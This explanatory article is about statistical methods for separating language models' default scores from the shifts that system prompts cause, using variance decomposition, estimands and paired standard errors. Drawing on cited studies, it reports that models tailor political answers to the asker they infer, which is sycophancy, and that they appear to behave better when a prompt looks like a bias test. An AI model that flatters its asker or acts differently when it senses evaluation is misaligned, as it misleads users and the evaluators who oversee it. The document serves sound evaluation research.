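# Separating Language Models' Default Scores from the Effects of Prompts

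## What is being compared: default scores, prompts and rating scales

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers compare these models by asking several of them the same questions and rating the answers on a numerical scale. A scale might measure how honest an answer is, how far it leans to the left, or whether it supports taking away somebody's rights. The rating depends on both the model and any instructions that come before the question. Companies that build on a language model usually write a *system prompt*, a block of text that the model receives before the conversation and that the user may never see. They can use it to ask for more of the quality that the scale measures.

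A model's score under such an instruction combines its default score, without any instruction, and the change the instruction causes. Anyone who ranks models has to choose which of these to rank them by, because the orders can differ.

### The experiment

The researcher picks several models and a set of test items, which may be questions, scenarios or requests for advice. Every model answers every item under a *reference prompt*, which is often no system prompt at all, and then again under a *prompt intervention*, which is text the researcher adds to change the scored behaviour. Because a language model's choice of words is partly random, careful researchers run each combination of model, prompt and item several times. A scorer places each answer on a scale whose range and labels stay the same throughout.

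Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, produced each scenario in eight languages, and asked eleven models to rate their support for the measure from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). In the reference condition, the models received no system prompt. The researchers then added one of two system prompts, which told the model that it was a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority.

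An empty system prompt may not be a neutral starting point. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on three sets of political questions, first under the default prompt of earlier studies and then with the asker introduced as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. All six models leaned left under the default prompt. The researchers point out that if a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking, a default score already includes some accommodation to an imagined asker. A default score is therefore always relative to a particular reference prompt, and readers can't fully know what a study measured unless it reports that prompt.

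The scorer can be the tested model itself, a person, or a second language model that reads the answer and grades it. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) gave 75 models the same prompt ten times and had each model write down its own ratings from 0 to 10, while 376 people did the same rating task for comparison. The study had no intervention, so it provides default scores but doesn't measure shifts. Samway and colleagues compared self-rating with a judging model. In one format the tested model picked a number from 1 to 5, and in the other it wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 placed on the same scale. The two formats gave noticeably different averages for some models. To check the judge, two people rated 100 of the paragraphs. They agreed with each other exactly on 56% and to within one point on 95%, and GPT-4.1 was two or more points away from a human rating on only four paragraphs.

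The choice of judge can matter as much as the texts. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), language models from several providers scored the same texts. Systematic differences between providers made up 33.4% of the variation in scores, and a residual 32.2% was disagreement about particular texts mixed with noise. If the same judge grades every model, its overall harshness has little effect on the ranking. A judge that favours one model's style does distort the ranking, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that this part of the error can be reduced only by adding judges, not test items. Keeping a scale fixed therefore also requires keeping the same judge or panel of judges.

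### Four invented models

Suppose that researchers score candour from 1 to 7, and that the added prompt asks for candour. They get these averages:

| Model | Default score | Level under the candour prompt | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 3.6 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| D | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

A model's *level* is its average score under one stated condition. Its *default score* is its level under the reference prompt. Its *shift* is its level under the intervention minus its default score, measured in scale points.

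The models rank A, B, C, D by level, with or without the candour prompt, and C, D, B, A by shift. Model A is the most candid and moved least, though it also started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. Both rankings are correct. Someone choosing a model to use as it comes would look at the first column of figures. Someone who plans to write a system prompt might care about the last column, or about the middle one, which gives the candour that users would get.

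A model's default score doesn't necessarily show how far prompts can move it. Among the models that Samway and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest average support for limiting rights by default, 2.27, yet the two system prompts moved it more than any other model. Under the prompt to defend government authority, its average came close to the maximum of 5, while Claude Sonnet 4, which moved least overall, averaged only 2.4. Across all the models, the researchers saw no apparent correlation between default scores and what they call steerability.

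Their steerability score is a model's highest average minus its lowest, which in practice is the distance between its levels under the two opposed prompts. This differs from a shift as the term is used here, because the calculation leaves out the default score. A model that starts in the middle and moves a point and a half each way gets the same steerability score as one that starts near the bottom and only moves up, by three points. The difference between these models matters to a company that plans to add only one of the two prompts.

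A shift in this terminology is always measured in scale points, because converting the same scores to percentages can change which model appears more responsive. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) measured how strongly two models' answers encouraged neurodivergent users to hide their traits, with two judging models rating each answer from 0 to 4. A system prompt that only described the user's condition changed almost nothing, with Claude's average going from 0.56 to 0.58 and GPT's from 0.78 to 0.76. When the prompt also included explicit instructions, Claude's average fell to 0.31 and GPT's to 0.50. Gupta and Buryi report these as falls of 44% and 36% from the original averages, which makes Claude the more responsive model. In scale points, GPT was more responsive, falling by 0.28 compared with Claude's 0.25. With only one answer per combination,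 that 0.03 difference is far too small to rank the models.

### What goes into a single score

Statisticians describe an experiment like this by writing each score as a sum of parts. For model *m*, prompt *p*, item *i* and run *r*:

$$Y_{mpir} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{mpir}$$

- $\mu$ is the overall mean, the average of every score in the experiment.
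- $\alpha_m$ is the model part: how far the model's average over both prompts lies above or below the overall mean.
- $\beta_p$ is the prompt part: how far the average of all the models under that prompt lies above or below the overall mean.
- $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ is the *model-by-prompt interaction*. It is whatever remains of a model's level under a prompt once the overall mean, the model part and the prompt part are in. If the intervention moved every model by the same amount, it would be zero everywhere.
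- $\gamma_i$ is the item part. Some questions draw candid answers from nearly every model and others from hardly any.
- $\varepsilon_{mpir}$ is run-to-run noise, the reason why the same model, prompt and item can give a 5 today and a 4 tomorrow.

The equation makes it easy to see why the two rankings differ. Write 0 for the reference prompt and 1 for the intervention, and average over items and runs. Every model faced the same items, so the item part is the same for all of them, and the noise mostly averages out. What remains is

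$$\text{default score}_m = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_0 + (\alpha\beta)_{m0}$$

$$\text{shift}_m = (\beta_1 - \beta_0) + (\alpha\beta)_{m1} - (\alpha\beta)_{m0}$$

The model part $\alpha_m$ cancels out of the shift, and the difference between the two prompt parts is the same for every model. A ranking by shift therefore depends only on the interactions, whereas a ranking by default score depends on the model part plus the interaction for the reference prompt. So a study can find large differences between models and a large average effect of the prompt without giving grounds for calling one model more responsive than another.

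Gupta and Buryi deliberately left the model-by-prompt interaction out of their regression because they wanted one average effect of the prompt across models, which is a reasonable aim. Their regression has a term for the prompt condition, a term for the model and an allowance for each question. The fitted equation therefore gives both models the same shift, so a reader who wants to compare the prompt's effect on each model has to go back to the separate averages.

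Sums of this kind come from generalizability theory, a branch of educational and psychological testing that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and Robert Brennan restated in 2001. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a longer version for language models, with extra terms for temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is) and several more interactions. His prompt term also differs, because it covers rewordings of one request, which he treats as random draws from all the wordings someone might have used. He requires these rewordings to keep the task, the rubric and the answer format constant. The researcher instead picked the candour prompt expecting it to change the answers, and wants to know about that prompt in particular.

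The short equation has no separate term for model-by-item differences, such as when a model is candid about medicine but evasive about politics. These differences end up in the last term, the "noise", and they can be large. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a set of repeated tests of reasoning, attributes only 0.6% of the variation to pure repetition when comparing models, while differences between systems on particular items are among the largest parts. Roughly a quarter of the variation remains unexplained.

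Only repeated runs can show how much of the last term is run-to-run variation. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the wording of test questions and ran each altered question once, so any random variation counted as sensitivity to wording. The paper therefore presents its figure for wording as an upper bound. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always take the most probable next word, does not solve the problem because, as Messing notes, it can hide the fact that two words were almost equally probable.

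Noise must be kept separate from chance in the choice of items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) does this by splitting the variance of a score into one part due to which questions were chosen and another due to the model's varying answers to the same question. It applies the same split to the difference between two models on shared questions. A shift is also a difference on shared questions, but between two prompts instead of two models. Subtracting one prompt's score from the other's on each item removes $\gamma_i$, which is the practical reason for using identical items under both prompts.

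### Two questions, two estimands

An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, as distinct from the estimate it produces. The term comes from statistics and is used in guidelines for clinical trials. Binette and Reiter (2024) brought it to the testing of AI models in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*. They define an estimand by four components: the population or scope the claim covers, the method for collecting data and handling problems in it, the measurement taken on each case, and the rule for summarizing the measurements.

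The question "Which model is more candid?" has no estimand until a condition is specified. If the condition is the reference prompt, the comparison uses each model's average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, over a set of items under that prompt. For "Which model responds more to the prompt?", the items and rating scale are the same, but the comparison covers both prompts and uses the difference between each model's two averages. Among the invented models, the answer to the first question is A and the answer to the second is C.

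Data handling, including the treatment of refusals, is the component that studies most easily overlook. If a researcher records a refusal as a neutral score, the model's level moves towards the middle of the scale, possibly under one prompt and not the other. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) ran each question under ten random seeds and left the run-to-run spread undefined if there were fewer than two valid answers; otherwise, a model that always refused would have looked perfectly consistent.

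A single score can also have two meanings, depending on its scope. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample, and two models can differ significantly on the test questions but not on the wider population. The same distinction applies to a model's candour on forty chosen items and its candour in general.

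Binette and Reiter use *rank reversal* to mean that an evaluation places one model above another when the opposite is true. The two orderings of the invented models are each correct for their own estimand, so they are not a rank reversal in that sense. Someone would be wrong to treat one ordering as the other, for instance by taking A's high default score as evidence that A will respond well to instructions.

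Researchers disagree about which quantity to estimate. Some would compare models by their default scores, because those describe the behaviour people see when nobody has added an instruction. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under twelve political personas in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*. They argue that the default score barely matters in deployment, and that the important measure is how far, and in which directions, a system prompt can move the answers. Others would postpone both comparisons until researchers have tried many wordings of each prompt. They can cite *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), where rewording a question and reversing its answer scale changed models' ratings of tweets by about one point out of five on average.

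## The case for comparing models by their default scores

People who would rank models by their default scores point to ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their business plan is any good rarely begins by telling it how candid to be, so they usually get whatever level of candour the developer's training produced. If most conversations go this way, a model's default affects far more people than its response to a prompt that hardly anyone writes.

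Choosing a model also means choosing its default score. Of the four invented models, C has the largest shift, but it reaches only 5.2 with the candour prompt, while B reaches 6.0. Model A scores 6.2 with no prompt. A buyer who picked C for its large shift would have to write a prompt and would still get less candour than A gives without one.

A default score is also more practical to measure, because it requires one condition instead of two, and it has less random error than a shift. This error is usually measured by the *standard error*, which is roughly how far a measured average tends to fall from the average that endless repetition would give. If run-to-run noise gives each of a model's two averages a standard error of 0.25, the shift between them has a standard error of about 0.35, because it includes the errors of both.

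All these arguments assume that default scores are fairly stable. If the scores changed a lot between runs, or with every small rewording, a ranking of models by these scores would mean very little.

### Stability in 26 models

Political questionnaires provide some of the evidence on stability. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three online political tests. The Political Compass has 62 statements and two axes, SapplyValues has 46 statements and three axes, and 8 Values has 70 statements and four axes. Each model took every test ten times at a temperature of 0.7, starting afresh each time. The researchers entered the answers on the official websites, which scored them with the same formulas used for human visitors.

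For each axis, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between models. This variance share, or *eta squared*, is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_m n\,(\bar{Y}_m - \bar{Y})^2}{\sum_m \sum_r (Y_{mr} - \bar{Y})^2}$$

where $Y_{mr}$ is the score of model $m$ in run $r$, $\bar{Y}_m$ is that model's average, $\bar{Y}$ is the average of all the scores and $n$ is the number of runs per model. The bottom line adds up the squared distance of every score from the overall average. The top line does the same after replacing each score with its model's average. If every model got the same score each time, eta squared would be 1.

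A second test measured the effect of wording. Seven models completed each questionnaire ten times, each time with a different opening line. The lines had nearly the same meaning, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition:" and "How do you feel about the following proposition:". The table gives the variance shares from both tests.

| Questionnaire and axis | 26 models, repeated runs: share due to model | Seven models, ten wordings: share due to model | Seven models, ten wordings: share due to wording |
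|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass, economic | 0.899 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Political Compass, social | 0.955 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 8 Values, economic | 0.926 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 8 Values, diplomatic | 0.906 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 8 Values, government | 0.929 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 8 Values, societal | 0.944 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| SapplyValues, economic | 0.890 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| SapplyValues, authority | 0.877 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
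| SapplyValues, progressive | 0.908 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The wording figures in the table come from the paper's appendix. For the economic axis of the Political Compass, the main text gives 0.969 for the model and 0.0053 for the wording. The published averages and standard deviations for the seven models give 0.99, which agrees with the appendix. With either pair of figures, the wording accounts for at most 1% of the variation.

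Grok 4.1 Fast inflates the model share because it was the only one of the seven models to score on the economic right, at 3.0 on a scale from −10 to 10. The other six scored between −6.3 and −2.5. Without Grok, the published figures still give a model share of about 0.97.

The authority axis of SapplyValues is less clear-cut, with the model explaining 73% of the variation and the wording 1%. Each model answered only once under each wording, so the remaining quarter or so mixes run-to-run noise with any differences in how models react to particular wordings.

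The ten opening lines were also very mild changes, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. In a study with bolder variants, wording would probably account for a larger share of the variation in scores. The results still show that defaults can persist through repetition and light rephrasing, which is the minimum needed to justify comparing models by them.

Sakhawat and colleagues also found some evidence that training sets the default score. They compared two Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the larger model moved from −0.49 to −4.24 and the smaller from −0.62 to −0.99. Two models from one family are too few to generalise from with much confidence, but the larger model's shift of nearly four points suggests that a developer's choices can matter a great deal.

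A stable score may still not measure the trait it is named after. Across the 26 models, the social axis of the Political Compass, which supposedly runs from libertarian to authoritarian, had almost no correlation with the authority axis of SapplyValues (0.05). It had a fairly strong negative correlation with the progressive axis (−0.64), so it seems to have measured cultural conservatism instead.

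The questionnaire scores also did not predict behaviour on a different task. When the same models rated the political slant of 1,063 news articles, their errors had no significant relation to their positions on the questionnaires. With only 26 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. Still, people ask chatbots about the news more often than they give them questionnaires. If default scores matter because users encounter them, they should be measured on tasks that users bring.

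### Measuring baseline spread

Baseline spread is how far apart the models' default scores are. The simplest measure of it is the range, the highest default score minus the lowest. The four invented models score 6.2, 5.0, 3.6 and 2.2, so their range is 4.0. The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, and it tends to grow as researchers add more models. Removing Grok from the seven models above cuts the economic range from 9.3 points to 3.8.

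The standard deviation uses every model. It is the square root of the variance, which is the sum of the squared distances between each model's default and the average default (4.25 here), divided by the number of models minus one. The invented models have a variance of 3.00, so their standard deviation is 1.73 points.

Both measures come out too large when the scores are noisy. Four identical models would still get slightly different averages by chance, and this would look like baseline spread. Since independent errors add to the variance, one can subtract them again:

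$$s^2_{\text{corrected}} = s^2_{\text{observed}} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{SE}_m^2$$

Here $M$ is the number of models and $\text{SE}_m$ is the standard error of model $m$'s default score. If every invented model has a standard error of 0.25, the correction lowers the observed variance from 2.997 to 2.93. If the standard error is 1.0, the correction lowers it to 2.0, so a third of the observed variance was noise. The corrected variance can be negative when the models' scores are close together and imprecise. Analysts then normally report zero, meaning that they have found no sign of real differences.

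The same calculation can be done for real models with the audit's figures. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the 26 defaults run from −6.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to −0.44 for Grok 4, a range of 6.1, with a standard deviation of 1.42 and a variance of 2.00. Each model's squared standard error is its variance over ten runs divided by ten, and the average across models is 0.025. Subtracting this average leaves a corrected variance of 1.98, so the spread between models is real. It covers less than a third of the scale, and all 26 models fall left of centre.

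That correction deals only with run-to-run noise. Generalising beyond the 62 statements would also mean allowing for the choice of statements, which would make the standard errors larger. The correction should include only the part of this added error that differs between models, because a set of statements that pushed every model one point to the left would change all the defaults without changing the spread.

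Some places in the ranking can also be uncertain even when the corrected spread is large. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged −4.990 and −4.993. A sorted list has to put one of them first, but the data give no reason to think they differ.

### What happens when models score the same texts

Models can also have stable tendencies as graders. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, seven models from seven developers read transcripts of 1,946 conference calls from 2024, in which managers of large American companies answered questions from financial analysts. Each model scored the managers' answers on thirteen measures, including how positive they were, how uncertain the outlook was and how clearly the managers responded. All the models received the same texts, definitions, scales and instructions.

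The researchers analysed each measure with a *crossed random-effects model*. In the notation used earlier, with $m$ for the language model and $i$ for the call, it is

$$Y_{mi} = \mu + \alpha_m + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{mi}$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is again the model part and $\gamma_i$ the item part, with the calls as items. The last term combines noise with particular models' reactions to particular calls. The design is crossed because every model scored every call. The effects are random because the analysis treats the models and calls as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely each term varies. The variances of the three terms add up to the total variance, and dividing each by the total gives its share.

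The shares given earlier, 33.4% for systematic differences between providers and 32.2% for the remainder, are averages over the thirteen measures. Differences between the texts made up the other 34.4%. The provider estimate already includes the noise correction described above. It is the variance of the seven models' averages, minus the remainder's variance divided by the number of calls.

The researchers fitted this model to raw scores because standardising them would have removed the differences between defaults. Analysts often standardise scores first, by subtracting each language model's own average and dividing by its own standard deviation. If one language model gives the calls an average uncertainty of 0.7 and another gives them 0.3, both average zero after standardising, so the provider share would be zero by construction. Standardised scores are still fine for checking whether language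 models put texts in the same order.

Provider differences are a nuisance to a researcher who wants to measure company calls, but they are what someone comparing models wants to measure. Their share of the variation in scores depends greatly on what the scale measures, ranging from 62.3% for uncertainty to 9.9% for positive or negative tone. For political risk the share was only 4.9%, but the researchers had left out two of the seven models because these gave a score of exactly zero to more than 99% of the calls. The other five gave scores above zero to between 12% and 42% of the calls. The small share therefore understates how differently the full set of models behaved.

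The provider share of one third in the study of conference calls can't be compared directly with the figure of about 0.9 in the political audit, because the first describes scores for single texts and the second describes questionnaire scores that each combine dozens of answers. Averaging over 40 texts would shrink the remainder from 32.2 to about 0.8, against 33.4 for the systematic differences, so about 98% of the variation in the models' averages would be stable. A few dozen items can therefore be enough to rank models by level even when single scores are noisy, provided that the items are a fair sample.

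The seven models were cost-efficient ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer models may differ less. The researchers repeated three of the measures on 250 calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. Agreement had been lowest for the proportion of names, dates, amounts and other specifics in the text, and the correlation between models' rankings of the calls on this measure rose from 0.37 to 0.61. For tone, the correlation barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.92. These correlations don't show whether the gap in levels has narrowed, because two models can rank the calls identically even if one always scores higher.

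### Which prompt is neutral?

The main objection to ranking models by their default scores is that measuring a default score requires a reference prompt, and no prompt is neutral. Three common choices of prompt can give the same model three different default scores.

One way to measure a default score is to leave the system prompt empty, although the question itself still gives some idea of who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* reports that when models described the likely asker under the default prompt, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models chose the option that Democrats favour 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the asker had claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The paper acknowledges that such replies are weak evidence of what goes on inside a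 model. But adding an explicit introduction from a university researcher who audits AI changed each model's results by no more than five percentage points, so on these questions the default prompt had about the same effect as that introduction.

A second choice is to test the product that the public uses. Most researchers question models through an application programming interface (API), which connects software directly to a model. Chat products can add moderation filters and a system prompt written by the vendor, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that these layers can change the output considerably. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both the API and chat products. The models scored as less hostile and less aggressive through the API, although one might expect the chat versions to have stronger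 safety restrictions. Personalization can add a further difference. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which bare API calls and real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions gave different replies to identical prompts.

This complicates the argument from ordinary use. Sakhawat and colleagues accessed all their models through an API, so their scores describe the defaults a software developer would get. Members of the public may get different ones.

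The third choice is a forced-choice format, which makes scoring easy but differs greatly from conversation. In the political audit, the system prompt described the task as a standardised survey for academic research, required a single answer code and prohibited explanations. The Political Compass offers no neutral option, and the prompt discouraged neutral answers on the other two questionnaires.

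Such details can matter more than rewording. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both halves of the audit. Its economic score averaged −5.3 with no opening line before the statements and −6.3 with the ten opening lines. The score was one point lower with an opening line, while the choice among the ten lines moved it by only about 0.2 either way. The vendor may have updated the model between the two tests, which would account for some of the change. Llama 4 Maverick's score moved by 0.2 points in the opposite direction.

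How researchers read a model's answers may matter even more. The smaller instruction-tuned Llama 3 model averaged −3.65 on the economic axis when it wrote its answers. The same model scored −0.99 in the comparison of training stages, where the researchers took the option it assigned the highest probability. The 2.7-point gap is almost twice the standard deviation between the 26 models, though the prompts may also have differed.

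A prompt that looks like a test can also change the behaviour being tested. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt contained test-like instructions and mentioned gender. The researchers suspect that models have seen many bias tests in training and behave better when a prompt resembles one. They call their evidence initial, and their prompts mentioned gender openly. But such an effect would make a model's default behaviour look better in a test than it is in ordinary use.

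Defenders of default scores can accept all this and reply that researchers should fix the reference condition and publish it. Heights above sea level are useful even though sea level is a convention. Readers need the full text of the prompt, how the model was accessed, the exact model version, the date, the answer format and the settings. *Same Text, Different Numbers* similarly recommends naming the model and version, partly because vendors retire old versions. Sakhawat and colleagues print their prompt template, so readers can see how much it differs from an ordinary conversation.

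The comparison with sea level is imperfect because choosing a different zero point changes every mountain's height by the same amount, while a new reference prompt can move one model's score by a point and another's hardly at all, as may have happened with Gemini and Llama. The earlier equation represents this difference with the interaction term for the reference prompt, which remains part of the default score however carefully researchers publish their methods. Publishing the methods lets others reproduce a ranking, but it doesn't make the ranking hold under other conditions.

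The test conditions should therefore depend on what the scores will be used for. A newspaper that wants to tell readers which chatbot is most candid should test the chat products, with ordinary questions and free-form answers. A company that plans to build on a model through the API can test it there with an empty system prompt.

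## The case for comparing models by how far a prompt moves them

Most companies write a system prompt for their finished products, so their customers seldom see the model's default behaviour. A company that dislikes the default can write instructions to counter it. When choosing between models, the company therefore mainly needs to know how far, and in which directions, instructions can move each one.

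Bućan and colleagues also argue that whoever controls the system prompt can correct an unwelcome default, whereas moving a model to a position that no prompt can reach requires retraining it or altering its internal activity. Most buyers can do neither, so the researchers consider a limit on how far prompts can move a model more serious than a biased default.

The argument extends to people who never write a system prompt, because their own words can move a model too. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that asked the same thing in the vocabulary of opposite camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the vocabulary moved the seven open-weight models to the opposite side of the issue in 16.9% of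 pairs, and the three closed models in 4.2%. The paired terms aren't exact synonyms, since "illegal" makes a claim that "undocumented" avoids, but real users don't pick neutral synonyms either. If everyday vocabulary can change a model's position, a default score describes fewer conversations than the argument from ordinary use assumes.

Comparing shifts also has a statistical advantage, because some measurement errors cancel out of the shift, as the model part $\alpha_m$ does. If a judge always scores one model's style half a point too high, both of that model's levels rise by half a point and its shift doesn't change.

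Subtraction cancels a judge's error only if the error is the same under both prompts, and even then a shift can be harder to measure than a default score. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three judging models rate answers to political questions from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The judges agreed closely about the models' default leanings, with rank correlations of at least 0.91 between any two judges. They agreed less about the shifts, even though subtraction had removed each judge's constant bias. The lowest correlation was 0.62 for shifts after the model learned who the user was, and 0.38 when the user also stated an opinion.

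### Twelve political personas

The audit by Bućan and colleagues is the most direct attempt to put this view into practice. It used twelve personas, each a system prompt of 70 to 250 words that assigns the model a set of beliefs. The personas cover four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian), each in a moderate, a stronger and an extreme version. A thirteenth condition, with no persona, measured each model's default. Seven models answered 70 questionnaire items ten times under every condition, choosing one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers converted the resulting 63,700 responses into positions from 0 to 100 on several political axes.

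The persona explained 88.2% of the variation in scores on the economic axis and 93.1% on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. The choice of model explained 2.5% and 0.7%. The interaction between model and persona explained 8.4% and 5.1%, so the models differed more in how their scores changed with the persona than in their average scores.

To check whether any long system prompt would have moved the models, the researchers gave DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 a 228-word persona with no political content. The model's position moved by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 under the four extreme personas.

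Bućan and colleagues concede that the persona share is large partly because they chose personas from across the political spectrum. They don't think this explains the small model share, since a model that resisted the personas would have made it larger. That reasoning is doubtful. Suppose two models start at 50, and opposed personas move one of them to 10 and 90 but leave the other at 50. Both models average 50 across the personas, so the model share is zero, and the whole difference between them appears in the interaction. A model that resists the personas raises the model share only if its score differs from the other models' average. More extreme personas also increase the total variation, which makes any fixed difference between models a smaller fraction of it. The shares of under 3% therefore don't show that the models' defaults are nearly alike. The earlier audit of 26 models, which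 used no personas, attributed most of the variation to the model.

For each model, the researchers also calculated the average distance between its default position and its positions under the personas:

$$D_m = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{p=1}^{12} \sqrt{(x_{mp} - x_{m0})^2 + (y_{mp} - y_{m0})^2}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the positions on the economic and society axes, and 0 stands for the condition without a persona. They call this average *dispersion*. It was highest for Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview, at 33.3 points each, followed by GPT-5 (31.4), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29.2), Grok 4.3 (28.8), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (26.5) and DeepSeek (24.0).

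These figures don't support a strict ranking, because the uncertainty intervals of neighbouring models overlap substantially. The researchers instead divide the models into a top three and a bottom four. They compare the two groups with a one-sided test, which they call descriptive, and report a p-value of 0.029. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real difference. But the researchers chose these groups after seeing the scores, and any seven different scores split into the highest three and the lowest four would give exactly the same p-value.

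A follow-up with new personas, each combining two political positions, gives better evidence that some models move less than others. The researchers marked each model's average position under four of these personas and measured the area the four points enclosed. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini covered between 11% and 15% of the political map, and the other four models between 23% and 39%. Grok, which had been in the less movable group, was now in the more movable one.

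### Estimating a shift

A shift is easiest to estimate item by item. The table shows how two of the four invented models, C and B, might have scored on five items. Their averages match those given earlier.

| Item | C, default | C, candour prompt | C's change | B, default | B, candour prompt | B's change | C's change minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
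| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 3.6 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

C's shift is the average of its five changes, 1.6. The same number comes from subtracting one average from the other, but the standard error depends on whether the analyst uses the pairing. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations of the item scores under the two prompts and $r$ is the correlation between them, the variance of the changes is

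$$s_d^2 = s_0^2 + s_1^2 - 2\,r\,s_0 s_1$$

Averaging over $n$ independent items divides this variance by $n$, so the standard error of the shift is

$$\text{SE}(\text{shift}) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

C's scores have a variance of 1.3 by default and 0.7 under the candour prompt. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.89 because items that score low under one prompt also score low under the other. The variance of the changes is therefore 0.3, which gives a standard error of 0.24 for the mean change. Treating the ten scores as unrelated would give 0.63. A researcher who has run each item several times should average the runs for each item and prompt before subtracting.

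To compare C with B, one subtracts B's shift from C's. Economists call this a *difference in differences*. In the notation used earlier, it is

$$\text{shift}_C - \text{shift}_B = \left[(\alpha\beta)_{C1} - (\alpha\beta)_{C0}\right] - \left[(\alpha\beta)_{B1} - (\alpha\beta)_{B0}\right]$$

This second subtraction removes the average effect of the prompt and leaves only the interaction.

The last column of the table gives a difference of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.24. With only five items, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either way. The interval is 0.9 to 2.3 for C's shift and −0.1 to 1.3 for the difference between C and B. The prompt clearly moved C, but we can't conclude from these items that it moved C more than B.

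Using the same items for both models also makes the comparison more precise if the items that move one model tend to move the other. Treating the two shifts as independent here would give a standard error of 0.40 instead of 0.24. In the audit by Bućan and colleagues, the rank correlation between two models' item-by-item shifts averaged 0.79 under the extreme authoritarian persona and 0.46 under the moderate one, so the gain from using the same items may be largest with strong prompts.

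The formula assumes the items are independent, but questions about one topic usually aren't. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested 40 framing effects, first across 23 combinations of topic and country and then with a method that allowed for similarity within each of the ten topics. Two effects lost statistical significance under the second method. For the model Command A, the effect of adding a politically slanted premise to multiple-choice questions stayed at 0.37 points, but its p-value rose from 0.017 to 0.102.

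Researchers can also estimate the error by simulation. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, drew items at random from their test set, allowing repeats, and recalculated every score from the new sample. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the uncertainty interval. For each item drawn, they included its answers under every prompt, which kept the answers paired across prompts.

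None of these methods can correct for using different questions under the two prompts. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that, averaged over nine models, framing a question one way moved answers 0.74 points from the default, while the opposite framing moved them only 0.23. However, they measured the default with questions from national election surveys and prepared the framed questions separately. The sizes of the two shifts therefore depend on the survey questions, although the 0.97-point distance between the two framings doesn't.

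### Missing answers

Refusals and unusable answers can bias a shift when they are more common under one prompt than the other. Suppose that, by default, C refuses to answer item 1, where it would have scored 2. Losing that low score raises its default average from 3.6 to 4.0. If C answers all five items under the candour prompt, its shift appears to be 1.2 instead of 1.6, so it looks less responsive to the prompt than it is.

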